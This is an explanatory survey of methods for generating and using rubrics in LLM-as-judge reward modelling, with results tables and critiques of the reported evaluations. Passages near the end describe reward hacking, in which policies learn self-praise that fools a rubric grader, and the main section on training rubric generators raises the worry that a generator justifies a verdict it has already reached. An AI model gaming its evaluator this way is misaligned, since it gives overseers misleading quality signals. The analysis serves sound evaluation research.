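Deng and colleagues also tried the RubricBench store on 255 medical queries from HealthBench, for which physicians had written the rubrics. They compared generated and expert criteria using F1, which combines precision (the share of generated criteria that match an expert one) and recall (the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric covers). RubricDuo covered only about a sixth of the physicians' criteria, and its F1 was 20.38%, barely above the 18.98% for rubrics written from the query alone.

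The rubrics were more useful than the weak match suggests. The judge scored the better response strictly higher in 47.9% of pairs, compared with 41.4% when it used rubrics written from the query alone. With 1,000 medical rubrics in the store, it did so in 52.0% of pairs, close to the 56.1% it reached with the physicians' own rubrics. Some general knowledge about evaluation carried over to medicine, but medical rubrics helped more.

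Human-written rubrics take far more work than preference labels. Three people worked on each of the 917 rubrics in RubricBench, for example. A hospital or company that already writes detailed marking guides could use those with little extra work. Other developers could try filling the store with criteria they infer from some preference pairs and test on others, though the RubricDuo experiments only cover human rubrics.

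### Training a rubric generator on preferences

A trained rubric generator keeps what it has learned in its weights and writes a new rubric for each query, so it isn't limited to stored criteria. OpenRubrics, CDRRM and Rubric-ARM all use preference pairs to train generators, but they optimise different objectives. In the table, R is the rubric, x is the query, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses.

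| Method | Objective for the generator | Labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | Maximise log P(R given x), where R is a rubric that passed a test | 35,600 in the dataset |
| CDRRM | Maximise log P(R given x, y⁺, y⁻), where R is a rubric that passed a test | 3,000 |
| Rubric-ARM | Maximise the chance that the judge, given a generated R, picks y⁺ | The general part of the OpenRubrics data |

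For OpenRubrics, Liu, Xu and colleagues show a language model a query with its ranked responses. The model writes a rubric made up of "hard rules", which are explicit demands of the query, and "principles", which are broader qualities that distinguish the better response. They keep a rubric only if the same model reproduces the labelled preference when judging with it. Then they train Qwen3-8B to generate these rubrics from the query alone, and train a second copy to judge responses with them.

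The generator therefore has to predict which criteria will matter without seeing the responses. For the dinner query, the training rubric might mention stock because its author had seen the risotto recipe. The generator can only learn that hidden animal products are a common problem in vegetarian recipes. Because the rubric doesn't depend on particular responses, a developer can generate it once and reuse it for any number of responses to the same query.

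The trained pair of models averages 70.1% over ten tests, or 73.0% with five votes, while an untrained Qwen3-8B that writes its own rubrics averages 57.7%. But some of the labels behind this result come from two existing reward models, which Liu, Xu and colleagues used to rank the responses to science and medical queries. One of them, the strongest Skywork model, was trained on more than 26 million pairs, so the count of 35,600 leaves out much of the preference data that produced the labels.

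CDRRM uses far fewer pairs and builds each rubric more carefully. Liu, Yan and colleagues first have a large teacher model analyse each response separately on the aspects that matter for the query, such as logic or safety. The teacher must support each point with words from the query and the response. It then compares the two analyses and writes a short rubric that explains the preference. As in OpenRubrics, a rubric is kept only if a judge using it picks the response labelled as preferred.

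The separate analysis makes a large difference. Averaged over the RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB benchmarks, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge scores 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a generator whose teacher wrote its examples in one step, and 85.8% with CDRRM's rubrics.

CDRRM's generator reads both responses before it writes the rubric. In one published case, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website, and the longer response breaks off in the middle of a sentence. The rubric requires the summary to be complete and not cut off mid-sentence. It also bans headings and bullet points, which the user never mentioned. A generator that saw only the query would have been unlikely to write either rule.

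This makes the rubric more precise, but it also means that the generator does part of the judging. The generator was trained on rubrics that favoured the winning response. A new pair has no labelled winner, so the generator may choose one itself and write criteria to match. The rubric can then look like an independent standard even though it justifies a verdict already reached. A developer also can't set such a rubric in advance or reuse it for other responses to the same query. Accuracy gains from CDRRM and from methods that use only the query therefore measure different abilities.

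Both of these generators learn by imitation, so their training doesn't check whether their own rubrics lead to correct verdicts. Rubric-ARM, introduced in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), starts with the same kind of imitation and then adds reinforcement learning. The generator writes several rubrics for a query, and each earns 1 if the judge then picks the labelled winner and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes the rubrics that scored above the group average more likely. The objective is the same as in *Auto-Rubric*, but the search is now over the weights of a model that writes rubrics.

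Training alternates between the judge and the generator, with one held fixed while the other learns. The judge trains first, receiving one reward for a correct verdict and another for addressing every criterion before it decides. Xu and colleagues argue that starting with the generator would make training less stable, because a rubric's reward would vary with an unreliable judge's verdicts as well as with the rubric itself.

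Rubric-ARM averages 74.8% on the same ten tests, 4.7 points above the OpenRubrics models. Training the generator before the judge lowers this average to 72.4%, and removing the reward for addressing every criterion lowers it to 72.6%. Nearly three-quarters of each drop comes from one small test, the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2, where accuracy falls from 41.9% to 24.4% with the changed training order and to 25.6% without the reward. With five votes, the overall drops shrink to 1.3 and 0.7 points. The evidence for these two design choices is therefore weaker than it appears from the averages.

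The evidence on new kinds of query is mixed. Xu and colleagues report 63.2% for Rubric-ARM and 60.3% for the OpenRubrics models on a benchmark of creative and other writing, which none of the compared models had trained on. But when Sun and colleagues ran Rubric-ARM on RubricBench, it scored 48.6% overall and only 28.8% on safety. GPT-OSS-120B scored 52.0% as a judge using Rubric-ARM's rubrics, compared with 55.2% using no rubric. A rubric generator can therefore improve on many familiar tests and still miss the unstated requirements that RubricBench covers.

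Because the generator's reward depends only on the judge's verdict, training the two models together could also lead them to settle on wording that works between them but is less meaningful to other readers. If the judge ignored the rubric entirely, all the rubrics for a query would earn similar rewards and the generator would learn nothing from them. An easy test is to swap the rubrics of two unrelated queries. If accuracy hardly falls, the judge has stopped using the rubrics.

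Jiang and colleagues extend the approach to a judge that grades each response alone, which makes it easier to rank many of them. Each criterion's score is the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", which makes ties rarer than a plain yes or no would. They also penalise long or repetitive rubrics. After a warm-up with labels from GPT-5-mini, training needs only preference pairs.

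### Why RubricBench scores don't compare across papers

Support Vector Rubrics scores 82.8% on RubricBench and RubricDuo scores 53.3%, but the two studies share little besides the name of the benchmark:

| Study | Judge | Test pairs | No rubric (%) | Rubric from the query alone (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash | 1,147 | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
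| Sun and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 1,147 | 55.2 | 59.0 | 83.1 |
| Deng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 230 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 75.1 |

Given the same human rubrics, the judges in these studies differ by up to ten points. RubricDuo could not have scored 82.8% in its own setting even if it had reproduced every human rubric word for word.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the judge is the same. Zhang and colleagues report 40.2% for GPT-4o-mini without a rubric, while Sun and colleagues report 56.1% for the same model on the same 1,147 pairs. The 16-point difference is more than twice RubricDuo's gain and may be due to different prompts or model versions.

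The bank closes about 99% of the gap and RubricDuo 22%, but comparing those shares removes only some of these differences. The bank learned from 36,591 labelled pairs, partly from the same source as the benchmark, and a program combined its verdicts. RubricDuo learned from 917 rubrics. To find out which works better, a developer would have to run both on the same 230 queries, with the same judge and the same way of combining verdicts.

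The same problem occurs outside RubricBench. Xu and Liu worked on both OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM, and both papers test an untrained Qwen3-8B that writes its own rubrics. Its score on precise instructions is 8.1% in one paper and 21.9% in the other. Because of such differences, only comparisons within a study are reliable, and even those depend on how fairly the baselines were run.

### Choosing a method for the available data

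No study compares all these methods on equal data, so the table below is a rough guide. It lists the amounts used in the published experiments, and less might be enough. Sun and colleagues, for example, report results only for the full set of 36,591 pairs.

| Available data | Range of queries | Suitable method | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 pairs | One kind of task, or broad quality in general chat | Fixed rubric, as in *Auto-Rubric* | Misses details specific to a query |
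| About 1,000 human-written rubrics | Many subjects with recurring requirements | Adapting stored criteria, as in RubricDuo | Small gain with a strong rubric writer |
| About 3,000 pairs and a strong teacher model | Varied, with both responses available before the rubric is written | Generator that reads the responses, as in CDRRM | The rubric may justify a verdict already reached |
| Tens of thousands of pairs | Varied, but similar to the training queries | Rubric bank, as in Support Vector Rubrics | Weak where the bank has few criteria, as on safety |
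| Tens of thousands of pairs and the means to train two models | Too varied for a stored list, with rubrics needed before the responses | Generator that reads only the query, as in OpenRubrics or Rubric-ARM | May miss unstated requirements |

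## Moving the rubric to another judge or a smaller model

A rubric is plain text, so a developer can write it with an expensive model and then run it on a cheaper judge. Whether the accuracy survives the move depends on which model writes the rubric and which one applies it:

| Arrangement | Main risk |
|---|---|
| One capable model writes the rubric and another judges with it | The wording may suit only the model that wrote it |
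| A large model writes the rubric and a small one judges with it | The small judge may be unable to carry out the checks |
| A small model writes the rubric and judges with it | The criteria may be wrong from the start |

On the dinner pair, a large model might write "Check every ingredient, including stocks and sauces, against the user's diet." A small model judging with that criterion can still miss the chicken stock in a long list of ingredients, and a small model writing the rubric may leave stocks out entirely.

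### Rubrics written by a different model

The propose-evaluate-revise loop keeps wording that works on the judge that tested it, so a rubric might be expected to work best for its own writer. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet each write a rubric, then tried every rubric with every model as judge. The results for GPT-4o on RewardBench 2 contradict that expectation:

| Rubric given to GPT-4o | Accuracy (%) |
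|---|---|
| None | 71.96 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 74.53 |
| Written by Qwen3-32B | 79.02 |

Using its own rubric gives GPT-4o about 48 more correct verdicts, and using Qwen3-32B's gives it about 132 more. The difference of 84 is unlikely to be due to chance, because it would be almost two standard errors even if switching rubrics had changed the outcome on every query. If GPT-4o tested its own criteria, as Qwen3-32B did in the main experiments, the quality of the criteria mattered more than fitting their wording to the judge.

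Claude 4 Sonnet was the most accurate judge of the three, but its rubrics helped the other models less than Qwen3-32B's did, so the most accurate judge doesn't necessarily write the most useful rubrics. The ranking of rubric writers is tentative because the repeated runs that measured variation between rubrics covered only those written by Qwen3-32B.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar loop to images. The judge is a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, and it has to pick the generated image that people preferred. In one experiment on HPDv3, a collection of such preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro always judges and only the rubric writer changes:

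| Rubric writer | Accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2 |

The paper claims that the 8B model's rubric closes more than half of the gap between using no rubric and using Gemini's own rubric, but the table gives 1.6 of 3.3 points, or 48%. The small model's rubric still helped a much stronger judge.

These differences are small compared with the variation between experiments. In the paper's main results, Gemini scores 76.6% without a rubric and 78.3% with one on the same benchmark, so the two experiments differ by 0.7 and 0.9 points, which is as large as the gap between GPT-5's rubric and Gemini's. Gemini's rubric may also have come first because Gemini writes the best rubrics or because it was the judge. Repeating the test with GPT-5 as judge would help separate these explanations.

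### Whether weaker judges gain more

Xie and colleagues suggest that explicit rubrics help weaker judges more. As evidence, they compare Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model that follows instructions less well. On RewardBench, the HelpSteer3 rubric raises Llama's score by 3.59 points and Qwen's by 0.57. Results on the other benchmarks support the claim less clearly. In the table, "Errors removed" is the gain divided by the error rate without a rubric.

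| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, no rubric (%) | Gain | Errors removed | Llama-3.1-8B, no rubric (%) | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.93 | 0.57 | 8% | 76.21 | 3.59 | 15% |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.37 | 6.54 | 26% | 43.80 | 1.56 | 3% |
| RM-Bench | 86.90 | 1.38 | 11% | 55.99 | 2.58 | 6% |
| JudgeBench | 73.14 | 2.57 | 10% | 61.71 | 1.86 | 5% |

Neither judge consistently gains more than the other. Llama gains more points on two benchmarks and fewer on the other two. Qwen was unlikely to match Llama's gain on RewardBench, because it would have had to correct half of its remaining errors. On average, the HelpSteer3 rubric adds 2.8 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama, while the UltraFeedback rubric adds 2.6 for Qwen and 2.8 for Llama.

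The full results cover seven judges. The table averages the four benchmarks, using the HelpSteer3 rubric, and orders the judges from weakest to strongest.

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4 | 2.4 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 4.0 | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 2.8 | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5 | 3.8 | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0 | 1.6 | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3 | 2.5 | 18% |
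| Qwen3-235B | 87.0 | 2.0 | 16% |

The gain in points is not clearly related to the judge's starting accuracy. The weakest judge starts with by far the most errors and corrects the smallest share of them, but one model is little evidence for a general rule about weak judges.

Xie and colleagues also call the rubric a "performance multiplier" that can't replace the judge's own capability. The data fit the claim about capability better than the term "multiplier", because the rubric doesn't raise scores by a consistent factor. On RewardBench 2, it multiplies Qwen3-8B's score by 1.09 and Llama's by 1.04, but on RewardBench the factors are 1.01 and 1.05.

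### Two losses

Qwen3-14B's RM-Bench score falls from 87.70% to 83.15% with the HelpSteer3 rubric. The text of *Auto-Rubric* doesn't discuss this drop. The paper's first version claims consistent improvement across model sizes and gives Qwen3-14B's average gain as 2.59 points, but that is the gain with the UltraFeedback rubric. With the HelpSteer3 rubric, it is 1.62 points.

The loss is about 540 of the benchmark's 11,943 comparisons. Scores for the 8B and 32B judges had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.25 points across repeated runs on RM-Bench, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the loss. Judge size doesn't explain it either, because the same rubric helps both of those judges.

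Another prompt, which uses principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, lowers Qwen3-14B's RM-Bench score by 2.83 points but raises the scores of the 8B and 32B judges. The 14B model may therefore handle some lists of principles badly, or the software may have misread the format of some of its answers. Reading 50 of the verdicts that changed from right to wrong would probably show which.

GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench also falls with the UltraFeedback rubric, from 68.29% to 65.71%. The difference is nine pairs out of 350, which could easily be chance. With the HelpSteer3 rubric, GPT-4o judges five more pairs correctly than it does with no rubric.

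Across seven judges, two rubrics and four benchmarks, 54 of the 56 scores rise. A general rubric will probably help a new judge, then, but Qwen3-14B's loss is large enough to justify testing each judge first. An average over several kinds of query would have hidden that loss.

### Small judges that compare one criterion at a time

Support Vector Rubrics gives the judge less to decide, because a program combines its verdicts on the separate criteria. Sun and colleagues built their bank of criteria with GPT-OSS-120B, froze it, and gave it to four other judges. Accuracy on RubricBench was as follows:

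| Judge | No rubric (%) | Rubric from the bank (%) | Gain from the bank (points) | Judge's own rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 82.8 | 27.6 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 77.4 | 22.1 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 80.3 | 24.2 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 80.2 | 23.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 82.4 | 18.7 | 57.6 |
| Average | 57.4 | 80.6 | 23.2 | 57.3 |

Every judge, including the smaller ones, gains at least 18 points from the bank. This is the best evidence that criteria fitted with one judge can work for others.

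The two GPT-OSS models have almost identical accuracy without a rubric, yet the larger one gets about 62 more pairs right with the bank. So a judge's accuracy without a rubric is a poor guide to how well it will apply criteria. Part of the difference may come from the bank's weights, which training fitted to the larger model's verdicts. But GPT-4o-mini comes within 2.5 points of that model even though the weights were not fitted to its verdicts.

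Having a program add up the verdicts may especially help small judges, because they no longer have to weigh the criteria against one another. Even GPT-OSS-120B sometimes fails at that. On one pair of Python answers, it rated the responses equal on the first six criteria of a human rubric and slightly preferred response A on the seventh, but chose response B overall. Adding up the seven verdicts would have given A.

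No experiment isolates this benefit. Doing so would require giving a small judge the same six criteria and comparing its overall verdict with the program's total. The criteria may also transfer well because they are easy to check. If many of them favour short answers, for example, a 20B judge can apply them about as reliably as a 120B one. The missing control that always picks the shorter response would therefore also help interpret these transfer results.

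### Small models that write their own rubrics

In that table, the judges write their own rubrics from the query alone, without labels. These rubrics lower the accuracy of three of the five judges. Qwen3.5-397B loses the most, so using a bigger model doesn't solve the problem. On twelve scores from more ordinary benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averages 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own.

A better judge can't do much for a poor rubric either. When Sun and colleagues kept Rubric-ARM's 8B rubric generator but replaced its 8B judge with GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on RubricBench rose by only 3.4 points.

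Small models write better rubrics when they start from labelled pairs. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, Qwen3-VL-8B gains an average of 4.4 points across four image benchmarks when it judges with rubrics it wrote itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro gains 2.3 points with its own. The two gains are similar as a share of each judge's original errors, at about 11% and 9%.

The small model also benefits from writing more candidates for each labelled pair before the merging step:

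| Candidate rubrics per pair | Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on HPDv3 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8 |
| 5 | 70.2 |
| 10 | 72.1 |
| 20 | 74.4 |

The check against the labels rejects fewer than 4% of the candidates in the main experiments, so filtering probably explains little of this rise. The merging step may produce a fuller rubric when it has more candidates to merge. The rubric is written only once, so generating 20 candidates per pair adds no computation when the judge is in use, unless it makes the rubric longer.

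The rubric barely changes how much Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy depends on the order of the two images. Without a rubric, the model picks the preferred image 84.5% of the time in the benchmark's original order, but only 49.9% of the time in reverse. With its own rubric, the figures are 86.0% and 54.4%. Gemini has nearly as large a gap, which suggests that a stronger model isn't enough to remove it.

The gap shrinks much more when the prompt for writing the rubric includes examples of human preferences with reasons. Qwen3-VL-8B then scores 90.1% in the original order and 79.8% in reverse. Its average of 85.0% is well above the 76.9% of the best trained reward model in the comparison. But the examples come from the benchmark's training data, so the rubric may reflect the benchmark's conventions as well as general standards. The result needs repeating on a different dataset.

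C2, Kawabata and Sugawara's method, addresses the uneven quality of rubrics written by small models. Some rubrics from their 8B writer helped an 8B judge a great deal, while others made it perform worse than it did with no rubric. C2 therefore trains on both helpful and misleading rubrics, which gives the judge examples of criteria to disregard.

### Training rubrics to work for another evaluator

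Developers can also make transfer part of the training objective. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, call a rubric transferable if a separate evaluator that receives it picks the labelled winner:

Transferability(R) = 1[the evaluator, given the query, image, both responses and R, picks the labelled winner]

Their main model, Proxy-GRM, has 7 billion parameters. It reads a query, an image and two responses, then writes a rubric, an evaluation and a verdict. If training rewards only the verdict, the model can choose a winner first and write a rubric to justify it. Qiu and colleagues therefore add a second model, the proxy, which they fine-tune on 5,000 examples to apply rubrics but never to write them. The reward for each output is

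reward = verdict + proxy + 0.5 × format

The verdict and proxy terms are each 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The format term is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The proxy stays fixed, so it can't adapt to the main model's wording.

| Proxy used in training | VL-RewardBench (%) | Multimodal Reward Bench (%) | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.17 | 85.28 | 82.94 |
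| Fine-tuned on examples | 75.22 | 85.62 | 82.94 |
| Then trained further by reinforcement learning | 73.38 | 84.78 | 81.76 |

The fine-tuned proxy adds three points on one benchmark and almost nothing on the other two. These scores measure the main model's own verdicts, so they are only indirect evidence of transfer. Qiu and colleagues also report that the rubrics raise the accuracy of evaluators not used in training.

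Extra training with reinforcement learning made the proxy less useful. The training rewarded only correct verdicts, so the proxy may have learned to pick the preferred response even when the rubric was bad. Bad rubrics would then earn full reward. The fix would be to reward a rubric only when the proxy does better with it than without it.

The definition has another weakness, because the model writes its rubric after seeing both responses. For a photograph of three dogs, it could write "The right answer counts three dogs." Almost any evaluator would then choose correctly, so the rubric would count as highly transferable, even though it is useless for other photographs. Transfer between judges and transfer between queries therefore need separate tests.

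### What a judge needs besides the rubric

A rubric lists what a judge should check, but doesn't give the judge the ability to check it. Sun and colleagues found signs of this limit in the 42 RubricBench pairs that GPT-OSS-120B got wrong both with the bank and with the human rubrics. In 19 of them, a suitable criterion was present but the judge couldn't apply it reliably. One of these pairs had a criterion requiring the response to start with a verb, another involved a chemistry calculation with errors in the steps, and some needed code to be run. Of the other pairs, 18 depended on taste and 5 probably had wrong labels.

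A smaller judge shows the same limit with human-written rubrics. In the RubricBench study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored at least nine points below four stronger judges given the same human criteria, so the difference must come from how well the judges applied them.

A simple model shows why a weak judge can have more to gain from a rubric and still gain less. Let o be the share of pairs that the judge gets wrong because it overlooks a deciding detail. Let a be the chance that it handles that detail correctly once the rubric mentions it, and h the share of pairs that the rubric turns from right to wrong. Then

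gain = o × a − h

As an invented example, suppose a weak judge has o = 25%, a = 20% and h = 2%, for a gain of 3 points, while a stronger one has o = 8%, a = 70% and h = 1%, for a gain of 4.6 points. If the checks were easy enough to raise the weak judge's a to 50%, its gain would be 10.5 points. A difference in how easy the checks are could explain why Llama-3.1-8B benefits on RewardBench but hardly at all on the harder RewardBench 2, although nobody has measured these quantities for either judge.

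A small model that judges poorly with a rubric may still learn to rank responses well through training. Llama-3.1-8B with the HelpSteer3 rubric averages 61.8% on the four benchmarks, about 29 points below Skywork's strongest reward model, trained from the same base model. Differences in how the papers average their scores can't account for a gap that large. A developer who must use a weak small model and has plenty of labels should probably train it on them.

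### Testing a rubric on a small judge

A developer can find out whether a small judge is good enough before relying on it:

1. Collect labelled pairs from the intended use, leaving out any that helped to write the rubric. Run the small judge with and without the rubric, and a larger judge with it. Show every pair in both orders.
2. Count the verdicts that the rubric corrects and the ones it spoils. If it changes whether the judge is right on 15% of pairs, a net gain of 3 points reaches two standard errors only with about 670 pairs. With 200 pairs, the gain would have to be about 5.5 points.
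3. Calculate the results separately for each kind of query, so that gains on chat can't hide a loss on code or safety.
4. Test each criterion with planted errors. Take 20 responses that satisfy it, make a copy of each that breaks it, and have the small judge say which version complies. For the diet criterion, the copy might replace vegetable stock with chicken stock. A judge that guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.
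5. Repair or reassign the criteria that fail. Some will work as two narrower checks, a program can handle word counts and formats, and a larger judge can take the rest.
6. Repeat the test whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

A developer could accept the small judge's verdict when it picks the same winner in both orders and send the remaining pairs to the larger judge. Suppose one call to an 8B judge uses 1 unit of compute and one call to a 32B judge uses 4. Running the larger judge in both orders uses 8 units per pair. If the small judge picks different winners in the two orders on 20% of pairs, the combined system uses 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6 units per pair on average. The small judge can be wrong even when both orders agree, so the developer should also use the labelled pairs to measure its accuracy on those cases.

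## Training a model on the rubric's verdicts

Developers can train a language model on a rubric's verdicts in two ways. The judge can label a fixed set of response pairs before training, or it can reward responses that the model writes during training. The first method is simpler and gives the model fewer chances to exploit faults in the rubric.

### Labelling pairs for direct preference optimisation

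Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. For each pair,

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the policy's probability for a response, π₀ is the frozen copy's, and β sets the scale. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a log ratio of probabilities in place of the reward model's score. Suppose training has made the curry recipe three times as likely as at the start and the risotto half as likely. With β = 1, the formula gives a probability of 6/7, or 0.86, that the curry is the preferred response, so this pair now has little effect on the weights.

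The rubric affects DPO only through the labels, so it has no effect on a pair if the judge would have picked the same winner without the rubric.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO for two passes over pairs that a judge had labelled using the HelpSteer3 rubric. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each policy's answers to a reference model's. The controlled scores adjust for length on AlpacaEval and for style, including length and formatting, on Arena-Hard.

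| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard (%) | Style controlled | AlpacaEval (%) | Length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| AI judge | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Checklists | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| HelpSteer3 rubric | 54.2 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 42.2 |

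Skywork's labels give the best raw scores, but the rubric's labels give the best scores once length is controlled for. Xie and colleagues conclude that the rubric reduces length bias, which they attribute to its criteria on clarity and conciseness.

However, they produced only the last row themselves and took the others from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Viswanathan and colleagues. All seven Qwen results from that paper, including two not shown here, fall by 3.4 to 8.5 points on Arena-Hard when style control is applied. Only the rubric-trained policy's score rises, by 2.8 points. A different judge model, prompt or software version could produce such a contrast even if the policies did not differ.

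The AlpacaEval results suggest a much smaller effect. Length control raises the starting model's score by 2.7 points but lowers the rubric-trained policy's by 0.6, so training seems to have made the policy's wins depend slightly more on length. The Skywork-trained policy loses 3.3 points, which fits the claim that the rubric encourages less padding than Skywork does, provided the settings match. But the rubric-trained policy leads by only 0.7 points after length control, equivalent to about six of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

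To test the claim properly, Xie and colleagues would need to evaluate the starting model and the Skywork-trained policy with their own setup and report response lengths. They would also need to train a model on labels from the same judge without the rubric. The "AI judge" row comes from the other paper, so it can't be used to tell whether the rubric or the choice of judge caused the difference.

### Turning criteria into a reward

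In reinforcement learning, each new response needs a reward. One option is to have the judge compare two responses and give the winner a higher reward than the loser. The other is to check each criterion separately and add up the results. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the sum

reward = Σ wₖmₖ / (sum of the positive weights)

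where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and mₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. With invented weights, the dinner pair works out as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Curry | Risotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ingredient fits the user's diet | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| The dish takes at most 30 minutes | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The recipe explains every step | 3 | 0 | 1 |
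| The response praises itself | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weights add up to 17, so the curry's reward is 14/17, or 0.82, and the risotto's is 8/17, or 0.47. If the risotto recipe also opened with a claim to be the perfect answer, its reward would fall to 4/17, or 0.24.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. In a group of just these two recipes, the average reward is 0.65, so training would make the curry more likely.

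A weighted sum gives partial credit and shows which criteria produced the reward. A pairwise verdict needs no weights, but it gives a narrow win the same reward as a clear one.

### Pairwise rewards for image generation

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* trains image generators on pairwise verdicts. The rubric comes from as few as 100 preference pairs and stays fixed during training. For each prompt, the generator makes two images, and a frozen judge compares them using the rubric. The reward is +1.0 for the better image and −0.1 for the other, applied equally to every step that turned random noise into that image. A penalty keeps the generator close to its starting version.

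The table gives results with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge. The starting model is FLUX.1-dev for the first four benchmarks and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 for the last. The third column appears to show the same training without a rubric.

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge without rubric | Judge with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (correct objects and attributes) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| DPG-Bench (long prompts) | 83.84 | 85.02 | 85.76 |
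| TIIF (following instructions) | 71.09 | 75.69 | 76.85 |
| UniGenBench++ (short prompts) | 60.97 | 64.76 | 65.89 |
| GEdit-Bench (image editing) | 7.54 | 7.79 | 7.85 |

Training raises every score, but the rubric accounts for only 19% to 39% of each gain. The rest comes from training on a strong judge's comparisons. The rubric contributes more on GenEval with BAGEL, another image generator, whose score rises from 0.82 to 0.87 without the rubric and to 0.92 with it. GenEval is the most convincing of these tests because it checks the images with object detection instead of a judge model.

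Gemini's verdicts are noisy because they depend heavily on the order of the images. Even with the rubric, its accuracy is 92.2% in one order and 64.4% in the other. If the order is random during training, this bias adds noise but doesn't push the generator in a consistent direction, because both images come from the same generator. Comparing each pair in both orders and skipping pairs with contradictory verdicts would reduce the noise, but would require twice as many comparisons.

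### Why a good rubric can fail under training

The paper rates its method's risk of reward hacking as low, partly because the judge is frozen and the criteria are explicit. A frozen judge can't drift, but the policy also trains against the same mistakes throughout.

A benchmark measures accuracy on responses that already exist. Training changes which responses the policy writes, and it favours whatever the judge overrates. If the objective is the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the starting model π₀, the best possible policy is

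π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward. Suppose one starting response in 1,000 assures the user that it meets every requirement, and this sentence fools the judge into adding 0.2 to the reward. On a benchmark made of such responses, the sentence appears in about 0.2% of pairs, so it can lower the judge's accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. But with β = 0.02, the formula multiplies the odds of the sentence by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the responses are otherwise equal, the best policy uses it 96% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

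Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies trained with rubrics learned to praise their own responses, for example by stating that the advice that followed was the most relevant. This praise often led the grader to judge the advice relevant. A rubric learned from ordinary preference pairs is unlikely to forbid self-praise, because few of the responses in those pairs would contain it.

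DPO with fixed labels is less prone to reward hacking, because the policy is never rewarded for finding a new exploit. It can still learn biases in the labels. If they favour length, for example, the policy may write responses longer than any in the training pairs.

### Criteria missing from the rubric

An incomplete rubric can't distinguish responses that differ only in something it omits. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses get full marks, although one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an unnecessary detail about how the product behaves in acid.

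They also put a limit on the damage from such omissions. If the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, then

error in the training gradient ≤ G × (total absolute weight of the omitted criteria)

where G is the root-mean-square size of the gradient of the policy's log-probability. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. Adding a wrong one introduces a new error, which the formula doesn't include.

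OnlineRubrics adds criteria to the rubric during training. At each step, for each prompt, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The method then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria per prompt, and adds these to the human-written ones before calculating the rewards.

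These comparisons have no preference labels, so o3-mini alone decides which differences are good and how much they matter.

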